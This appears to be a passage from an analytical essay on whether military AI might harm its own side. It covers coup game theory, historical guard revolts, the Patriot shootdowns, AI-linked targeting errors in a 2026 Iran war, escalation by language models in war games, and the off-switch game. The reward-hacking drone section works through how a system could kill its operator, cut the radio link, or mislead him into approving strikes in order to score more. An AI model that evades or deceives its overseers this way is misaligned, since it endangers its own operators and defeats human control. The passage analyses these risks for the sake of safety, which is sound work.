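| Chance that a coup succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the army beats the enemy | 80% | 50% |
| Value of loyalty | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Value of a coup | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| The general's choice | coup | loyalty |

A stronger enemy lowers the value of both staying loyal and staging a coup, because the general is more likely to be killed and lose his salary or the throne. The throne is worth more than the salary, so he loses more if he has seized it, while the burden of staging a coup stays the same. A coup therefore becomes less attractive, an effect McMahon and Slantchev call "circling the wagons".

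A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always prevent a coup by choosing the right size of army. With the same numbers and a very competent general, the best army against the small threat would have a strength of 3. But the general stays loyal only up to about 2.2, so she keeps the army at that level, and its chance of beating the enemy falls from 75% to 69%. Against the large threat she would want a strength of 4, and the general stays loyal up to about 4.5, so she can arm him fully. She is not better off overall, because the army has only a 50% chance of winning.

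The ruler has a problem if the general knows more about the enemy than she does, which is likely because studying the enemy is his job. Suppose she builds the army of strength 4 and the threat turns out to be small. The general attempts a coup, which she has a 20% chance of surviving. She must then face the enemy without him, so her chance of surviving both is about 4%. If she instead keeps the army at 2.2 and the threat turns out to be large, her chance is about 35%. Based on these chances alone, she should risk the bigger army only if she is more than about 82% sure that the threat is large. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, rather than the threat itself, causes coups.

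Some evidence supports this. Piplani and Talmadge, whom McMahon and Slantchev cite, found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, though that may be because war leaves officers less time to plot. The theory is hard to test directly because nobody can measure what a general privately believed about the enemy. In Mali, for example, soldiers overthrew the president in March 2012 during a rebellion in the north. McMahon and Slantchev use the case to show that new rulers inherit the old threat, but in this case a serious threat also failed to keep the army loyal. The theory could still hold if the soldiers underrated the rebels, but almost any coup could be explained that way.

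McMahon and Slantchev also reject the common view that rulers who fear their generals should appoint loyal but incompetent ones. In their game-theoretic model, the ruler always does better to pick the most competent general and limit his resources. They tried to trace 27 of Saddam Hussein's senior commanders after the Iran–Iraq war. Of the 23 they could trace, 19 had kept their posts or been promoted, though they call this evidence only suggestive. Applied to AI, their advice would be to use a capable system and restrict what it can access, rather than hope that a less capable one will be harmless.

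An army can betray a ruler by staging a coup or, as Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, by standing aside while a popular uprising removes him. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the old one. Software could be an extreme case, since a conquering army might change the passwords and go on using the same program.

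### Two guards who seized power

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, built up a regiment of mamluks, slave soldiers whom dealers had sold as boys. Most were Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. They arrived without families or local allies, and the sultan expected them to depend on him alone. In June 1249 Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army. The sultan died that November, while his heir, Turanshah, was in Mesopotamia.

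The mamluks passed up an excellent opportunity for a coup and fought the crusaders at Mansura in February 1250. The Egyptians captured Louis in early April, and on 2 May the mamluks murdered Turanshah. One of their commanders soon became sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

The timing closely fits the idea of circling the wagons. McMahon and Slantchev's basic game ends when the enemy attacks, but they suggest that the sudden end of a threat could leave a ruler facing an army built to meet it. That is roughly what happened to Turanshah. But he had also started giving important posts to his own followers, and chroniclers report that he threatened the mamluks. In the game's terms, *b* fell at the same time as *T*, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

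The Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperor, fits less well. On 28 March 193 some of its soldiers killed the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months and had tried to restore discipline. The guard then sold the throne to Didius Julianus, who outbid a rival at its camp by promising each soldier 25,000 sesterces.

Rome faced no serious foreign threat that spring, as the theory would lead us to expect. But the guardsmen were already the best-paid soldiers in the empire, and they wanted a bonus rather than the power to rule it. They also created their own enemy, which cannot happen in the game because the threat there is the same whoever holds power. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome claiming to avenge Pertinax. Julianus was dead by early June. Severus ordered the guardsmen to parade without their weapons, surrounded them with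 his own troops and dismissed them all.

Rome's Praetorian Guard was too weak to protect the state against a serious enemy, since it was no match for the frontier legions, but it could kill an emperor because it had access to him. The usual wording of the dilemma, that a force strong enough to protect is strong enough to overthrow, therefore overemphasizes strength. For AI, the comparable question is which networks, weapons and people a system can reach, because a fairly modest program could do a great deal of damage with the right access.

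Both cases are famous because the guards turned on those they protected, so we can't use them to estimate how often guards do this. Even in the Roman case, the guard had served many emperors without killing them.

### What carries over to machines

McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would like to rule, because otherwise the ruler would have nothing to fear. That need not be true of a machine. A target-recognition program would gain nothing from ruling, so the general's calculation doesn't apply to it, though it could still kill its own side by mistake. The calculation becomes relevant if a system pursues a goal and its operator can stop it, because turning on the operator could let the system finish its task without interference.

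An AI guard might lack most of what keeps soldiers loyal. Soldiers draw pay and expect pensions, and their families live in the country a coup would throw into disorder. They have friends in other units and may belong to a church or a political party. These divided loyalties can cause trouble, but they also mean that a plotter can't count on everyone he approaches, and coups have sometimes failed because soldiers refused to join.

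A failed plotter may also face a firing squad. If that penalty, *c*, is zero in the game, a stronger enemy reduces the value of loyalty and of a coup by the same proportion, so it can't change which is better. A system that loses nothing by trying would have as much reason to turn on its operator during a desperate war as in peacetime. It also might have no stake in which side won. The result that a grave threat keeps the guard loyal may therefore not apply to machines.

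Copies of one AI model create a further problem because they can share a flaw. If a hundred guards each have a 1% chance of turning on the palace tonight, and they decide independently, on average one will turn and the other 99 can deal with him. If a hundred copies of one model share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing tonight, probably nothing will happen, but if the flaw does appear, all hundred will turn together. The average number of traitors is the same, but only the palace guarded by copies is likely to fall. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because copies in different situations receive different information and soldiers often mutiny in groups. Still, human plotters have to find one another and keep a secret, and copies with the same flaw might not have to do either.

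Rulers' usual remedies against coups would need some changes to work against AI. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, which discusses the political scientist Erica De Bruin's work, coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep other armed forces outside the military's command, though this may have downsides. Two automated forces would check each other much less if both ran the same model. Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* attributes the durability of regimes founded by rebels to another remedy, leaders sharing power with their commanders. It is hard to see what a government could offer a program in the same way.

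However, many of the motives that make human guards dangerous come from needs that a machine doesn't have. It won't go hungry like Plato's dogs, demand a bonus or try to make its son sultan. The mamluks are therefore only a limited warning about machines. Al-Salih's system removed their family ties, but they still had ambitions, could fear for their lives and formed close ties with one another.

A machine is also much easier to test than a human guardian, and engineers can control it more closely than any ruler has controlled a general. Plato wanted to watch his guardians from childhood and expose them to every temptation, but a city can do this only so many times, and the candidate remembers each test. Engineers can put a copy of a model through ten thousand simulated crises and erase its memory after each one. They can search its internal workings for signs of trouble, though they only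 partly understand them. They can also record every command it gives and deny it access to anything it doesn't need.

But an army gets these advantages only if somebody does the work, and some of the Pentagon officials GAO questioned could not promise that anyone would. Tests also cover only the situations testers think of, and a system may face quite different ones in a war. Building a machine without ambition is also harder than it sounds, because developers do not write a language model's motives line by line. They train the model and then have to find out what tendencies the training produced. They are in much the same position as Socrates, who would not promise that his guardians' education was the right one.

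## Have military machines already harmed their own side?

Military machines have already killed people on their own side by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software was far simpler than a language model and had no goal of its own. Error is the best documented of the four routes, partly because armed forces usually hold an inquiry when they kill their own people.

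### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks by features such as speed, height and direction. The crew can approve each shot. Ballistic missiles leave little time to react, so the crew can also set the system to fire by itself at anything it classifies as one.

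On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought they were under attack. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. When they got no reply, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

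The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several problems. The Tornado's transponder was not working, probably because it had lost power. The computer's rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world rather than the few that Iraq might have, and was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The crew were fully trained, but they had practised recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms, and had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

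The crew also had only about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see all the air traffic around them.

The software rule was probably the easiest of these to fix. Transponders will sometimes fail in a war, and a crew who think a missile is coming at them won't want to wait. But somebody could have narrowed the rule before the invasion, when there was plenty of time. The crew made the final decision, but the people who wrote and approved the rule had already heavily influenced it.

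A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning that a radar was targeting him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and hit it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Hornet accident happened despite a new precaution. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a crew had to take an extra step before anything could fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, reconstructs the accident in *Army of None* (2018). As the batteries moved towards Baghdad, their radars probably interfered with one another and produced tracks of missiles that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters saw one of these tracks and told a battery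 to ready its launchers. The officer had not ordered anyone to fire, but the battery's computer was still set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The officer understood "ready" to mean that the crew could shoot if told to, but the order removed the last thing stopping the computer from firing. The precaution depended on everyone remembering which mode the machine was in.

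The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and judged at least eight of those engagements successful. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

With numbers like these, many of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false. Suppose it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it will make about four such mistakes alongside nine correct alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms will be false. A crew who know the computer is right 99.99% of the time might reasonably, but wrongly, think they can trust any particular alarm.

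The board concluded that Patriot was too automatic for a war like this one and recommended giving operators more control. That control would be harder to exercise during a heavy missile attack, when the automatic setting that led to White's death might save a city.

People also kill their own side without automation. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, about a quarter. In 1994, two American fighter pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters by eye over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The Patriot accidents therefore don't show that automation makes friendly fire more common. To find out, we would need to know how many aircraft and missiles human crews without computers would have misidentified in the same conditions, which we can't measure.

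### The gun at Lohatlha

People often cite an accident in South Africa as a case of a robot weapon going out of control. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatlha, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired on the soldiers beside it, killing nine and injuring more than a dozen. The gun had two 35-millimetre barrels, and a computer could aim it automatically. Early newspaper reports described it swinging around and firing wildly until it was empty, and commentators suggested that a software fault caused the accident.

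The military's inquiry instead blamed the undetected failure of a mechanical part that helps turn the barrels from side to side. The crew were firing at ground targets, with people rather than the fire-control computer aiming the gun. The gun jammed, and while the crew were dealing with the jam, it swung left and fired a burst along the line of neighbouring guns.

If that is right, the accident was a mechanical failure, more like a rifle bursting in a soldier's hands than like the Patriot incidents. No software rule identified the soldiers as targets, no sensor error made them look like targets, and nobody seems to have had time to make a bad decision. Stronger parts and a physical stop to keep the barrels from pointing at the neighbouring crews would have protected the soldiers better than any improvement in the computer.

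### Automation bias

The Patriot crew's trust in their computer is an example of *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it properly. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error it produces. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flying task that required them to watch gauges and respond to certain events. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about four in ten of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed almost none of those events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, most students followed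 the aid.

These were students in a laboratory, and professionals whose lives depend on a decision may be more careful, though the Patriot crew were professionals and their training had encouraged the bias. The bias is also hard to train away, because trusting a reliable machine is usually sensible. An operator who checks 500 alerts and finds them all correct will learn that checking wastes time, and may then miss an error in the next one.

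Some people have the opposite fault and ignore good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice somewhat, and those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much. The bias then levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore leave a soldier more likely to accept a bad recommendation than no course would.

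### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to four anonymous sources cited by CNN on 18 September (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The Pentagon had not publicly confirmed the story.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot to examine information the command had about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials.

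The officials treated the report like any other. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

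Automation bias explains the analyst's mistake but not the commanders', because they did not know they were relying on a chatbot. They trusted a report in the usual format from a colleague whose job was to check such things. By putting the chatbot's conclusion into that format, the analyst removed the best clue that it needed checking. A label showing which claims came from a model, and what evidence the model had used, would have taken little effort to add.

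One source said the report had "almost started a war". Boarding a merchant ship could have led to war, but China might instead have protested and demanded compensation, as countries usually do after such incidents. Some coverage went further than the evidence. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions World War III, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack on the ship, though the sources described preparations to intercept and board it.

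Human checking caught the mistake, but only just. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the forces had no common rules for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets. We know about this case because somebody noticed the mistake and others talked to journalists. A false report that led to a pointless patrol or a wasted missile might never become public.

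### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike is the best documented case of people relying too heavily on a modern AI targeting system. The victims were Iranian civilians, so this was not a case of an AI system turning on its makers, but the same mistakes could kill soldiers on the system's own side.

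Counts of the dead differ. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave a toll of at least 168. Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks that figure down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of one of the teachers. Bloomberg, which spoke to officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, puts the number of children at at least 123.

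The Trump administration first suggested that Iranian forces were responsible. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report by mid-October, so accounts of its findings come from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The school's site had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the rest by 2017, and a football pitch, bright paint and children's play markings by 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence system that was not connected to the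 main database planners used to develop targets. Others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody updated the database.

Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, comes from the company Palantir. In the Iran war it combined radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who explained in March that Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to attack it. Every US combatant command has the system, according to a writer who published a book about it and was interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment.

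Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, according to investigators who spoke to Bloomberg, some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and Maven helped reduce much of that work to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near targets and suggest safer ways to strike, and none of their members reviewed the Minab site.

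American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once and had prepared some targets earlier, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone took to approve a target. But officials told Bloomberg that the order for such a large assault left less time to finalise the list.

Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people, noting that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

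This defence is partly right. A planner using paper files would also have missed a warning in a system that nobody had connected to the files. But the defence presents human error and reliance on AI as alternatives, whereas the officials say the staff erred by relying on AI for a check it was not performing. Even if Palantir is correct that Maven did everything it was sold to do, the staff may have been less careful because they had it.

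Reports also disagree about the role of Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference matters for assigning blame, but neither account shows that Claude selected the school.

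A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the mission's work and said only Iran had committed war crimes.

Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This is a good use of AI, because software can compare thousands of old and new images without the lapses in attention that people have. It could also repeat the original problem if staff assume that a target with no flag is safe to strike, because the tools can't find a warning in a database they can't read.

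Friendly troops could be at risk for the same reason. Suppose a special forces team moves into an abandoned enemy barracks and reports its position through a system that doesn't feed the targeting database. The planners would see a military building on the list, with no sign that their own soldiers were inside. One of CNN's sources raised this danger when discussing the ship, saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent deaths of civilians or friendly forces.

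### Language models in war games

A commander might also ask a language model whether to escalate a conflict. Bad advice could harm the commander's own country much more than a single misdirected missile would, because the enemy would retaliate. Norbert Wiener worried about machines that would pursue victory even at the cost of their own side's survival. Researchers have tested how current models behave by having them play war games.

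An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries over 14 turns and chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes with little warning, and often started arms races, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. The most violent was GPT-4 without post-training, a version that a defence ministry would be unlikely to use. Developers have since replaced all these models.

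Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games, which lasted 329 turns in total. The simulated crises included territorial disputes and threats to a government's survival.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from about 30 moves, ordered by severity from surrender, through diplomatic pressure and conventional fighting, to an all-out nuclear attack. Sometimes a move was accidentally more violent than the one the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was unintended. Some games had a deadline that the players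 knew about, and others were open-ended.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one player used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. News reports often describe this as the models using nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but few games ended in a full nuclear war.

The 95% figure also doesn't mean that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions. The games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. If there were a 17% chance of a nuclear strike on each turn, about 95% of games of that length would include one. A 17% chance is much lower than 95%, though it would still be terrifying in a real crisis.

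Other results better indicate what advice the models might give. No model ever surrendered or made a concession, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the violence for a while. Threats usually led the opponent to escalate rather than back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them. In games with a known deadline, it became much more aggressive as the deadline approached, and it won most of them.

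Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that we can learn much about real crises from this. The models played a game in which territory decided the winner, nobody could die, and the rules listed nuclear strikes among the available moves. A model may have treated the exercise as a strategy puzzle or imitated the thrillers in its training data. People also use nuclear weapons in games when they would never do so in office, and Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and an adviser asked for options may properly include some terrible ones.

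*Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), compared the choices of more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating players in the same crisis. The people and the models agreed on many of the broad choices but differed significantly in individual actions, and the models' choices depended on their instructions. This suggests that models aren't simply inclined toward violence, and also that a general cannot assume they will reason like a human staff officer.

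Defenders of the games can reply that a real adviser would also work from a written description of a crisis, often with a goal and a deadline. If mentioning a deadline changes the model's recommendation from caution to attack, a staff officer could unknowingly change the advice by adding a sentence about timing. This could happen whether or not the model believes the crisis is real. The advice may lead to an attack even if nobody gives the model authority, since a tired president might accept the first plausible option on the page.

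The games are therefore poor evidence about how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war, but good evidence that its advice needs testing before anyone relies on it. A useful test would give models and experienced officers the same briefing, vary one detail at a time, and see whose recommendations changed for bad reasons. Nuclear crises would be only a small part of the test, because staff are much more likely to ask a model about decisions such as whether to board a ship.

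### Keeping human judgement over force

Governments usually propose human control as the remedy for machine error. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by deciding where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon and what kinds of target it may attack. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although people often think it does.

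The 2023 directive also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can understand, and steps to reduce the chance of unintended attacks. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. This exemption is sensible, since a crew cannot assess fifty incoming missiles individually, but it covers the kind of work that Patriot was doing in 2003.

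The directive would have done little to prevent the other mistakes, because a rule focused on which machines may fire can easily miss software that influences people's decisions to fire. Maven is decision-support software, and people ordered the Minab strike. The chatbot that misread the ship's cargo was even further from being a weapon.

In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to carry out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2026 members were negotiating over a new defence bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate draft would also try to force disclosure of this and other inquiries into civilian deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike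 past November midterms*. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still going on. Because the House deadline would start only when the Pentagon declares the report complete, the Pentagon could delay disclosure by keeping the inquiry open.

Publishing the report would still be valuable. British investigators had access to the details, so they could explain how the Patriot's broad rule led to the Tornado's loss, and other armed forces could then check their own rules. But publication alone would not give anyone more time to examine a target.

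In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that intelligence officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. His sources were unnamed, and the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined targets independently. If his account is right, a person approved each strike but had almost no chance of noticing a mistake.

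Ben Green examined the same problem outside the armed forces in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and the research on how people supervise algorithms, and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because a government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it.

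A human check can work if the person has information the machine lacks, enough time to use it, and permission to refuse without damaging their career. The officials who stopped the boarding apparently had all three, though they acted very late. The Patriot crew had little independent information and about a minute to use it. The planners at Central Command may have been allowed to reject the Minab target, but they didn't know that an analyst had already supplied the reason to do so.

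Armed forces could test whether their checks work by secretly adding false targets to training exercises and counting how many the officers reject. If officers approve nearly all the false targets, their approval is a formality, whatever the directive requires. The tests would take time and embarrass some officers, but they would do much less harm than discovering the problem in a war.

When an attack comes too quickly for anyone to check, people have to make their judgements beforehand. Engineers and commanders can decide what the machine may treat as an enemy, in what area and for how long, and can test those rules against the friendly traffic it will meet. In the Tornado's case, they would have had to ask before the invasion which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had, and whether an aircraft coming in to land in Kuwait would look like one.

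## Would a machine rewarded for winning attack whoever can stop it?

Norbert Wiener thought that a machine trained on war games might win a war on points at the cost of the country. His evidence was draughts programs that studied past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to factors such as lost pieces and freedom of movement. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the programs could beat their own programmers.

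Wiener expected armed forces to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them, so the machine would have to learn from games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won the game but sacrificed "national survival". In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, he added that such a machine would accept its own side's destruction unless the programmers had made survival part of the definition of victory.

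Wiener also doubted that people would stop such a machine in time, because it would act faster than they could follow. He compared them to a driver who reacts only after hitting the wall. His machine finishes before people understand what it is doing, so it doesn't attack anyone who tries to stop it. In a slower war, the operator would have time to intervene and keep the machine from earning points.

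### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described this situation at a conference in London. He said the Air Force had trained a drone in simulation to find surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator deciding whether to attack. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes him as saying that the drone was sometimes ordered not to attack but "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* gives the second half of the story, in which the drone instead destroys the communication tower that the operator uses to stop it.

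None of this happened, even in a simulation. After the story spread, Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Vice's *AI controlled drone goes rogue kills human operator in USAF simulated test* quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment". He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

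Whether a machine would plausibly attack its operator depends on how its designers award points. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and gets 10 points for each one it destroys. It scores 100 if it destroys them all but 60 if the operator forbids four of the attacks, so it would gain 40 points by removing the operator.

The designers could subtract 50 points for harming the operator. Attacking him would then leave the drone with 50, less than the 60 it gets by obeying. But cutting the radio link harms nobody, so it would still earn the drone 40 more points than obeying. If the designers penalised that too, the drone could fly behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach, or hit the four sites before the operator has time to look at them. Each penalty blocks only one method, so the drone could still gain the 40 points by any method the designers haven't thought of.

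Awarding points only for attacks the operator has approved would be better. Killing the operator would then reduce the score from 60 to zero, because he could no longer approve any attacks. Hamilton's story is a little odd because the operator is supposed to approve each attack, but the drone somehow earns points without his approval.

Even with this fix, the drone would still gain 40 points by getting the operator to change his mind. If training rewards approvals, it will favour whatever descriptions of a target get approved, including exaggerated ones. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, would make this easier. The problem would also be harder to notice, because the drone would not be attacking its own side.

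For the drone to gain from cutting the link, the attempt must also be likely to work. Suppose the operator ends the mission after noticing an attempt, leaving the drone with no points. If the attempt works with probability *p*, it earns 100*p* points on average, which is more than 60 only if *p* is above 60%. A second radio link and an independent monitor could lower *p* enough to remove the incentive, even if the scoring is bad.

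This matters only if the drone can take some action that affects the operator or the link, and something connects that action with a higher score. In reinforcement learning, that connection can form if the drone happens to cut the link during training and its score rises. This requires a simulator that includes a link the drone can cut. After training, many such systems repeat what they have learned and do not look for new ways to score.

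A planning system, which predicts the results of several actions before choosing one, could discover the same trick for the first time in the field. An agent built on a language model might too, because it has learned about radios and chains of command from text. The drone in Hamilton's story would therefore be more worrying with a good planner than with a simple trained reflex.

Hamilton was wrong to think the experiment isn't needed. Engineers could put an operator and a breakable link into a simulator, deliberately use the flawed scoring, and see how long a simulated drone trains before it learns to attack either one. They could then check whether their fix stops the attacks, at far less cost than testing a real drone.

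### The off-switch game

Penalties are meant to discourage a system from avoiding the operator's order, but the order is still an obstacle to the system. Another approach is to build a system that treats the order as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a system would let a person switch it off.

In their game, a robot is considering an action. It wants whatever is best for its human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

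Suppose that a military system has found what looks like an enemy missile launcher. There is a probability of 0.8 that it is one, and then a strike is worth +10 to the system's own side. There is a probability of 0.2 that it is a friendly vehicle, and then a strike is worth −20. If the operator never makes a mistake, the choices are worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- deferring to the operator: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

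Deferring is worth more because the operator stops the bad strikes. Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the strike is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This falls below 4 once *e* exceeds one third, so the system then does better by bypassing the operator.

A more confident system demands a much better operator, as the same calculation shows:

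| System's confidence that the strike is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect operator | Operator error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A system that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring, and loses something if the operator makes a mistake. This calculation depends on the system's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. A recognition program that is wrongly 99% sure it is right would therefore treat an operator who is wrong once in twenty decisions as a hindrance.

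Sometimes a system should ignore the person with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They advise designers to make a system as uncertain as the evidence warrants, because an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

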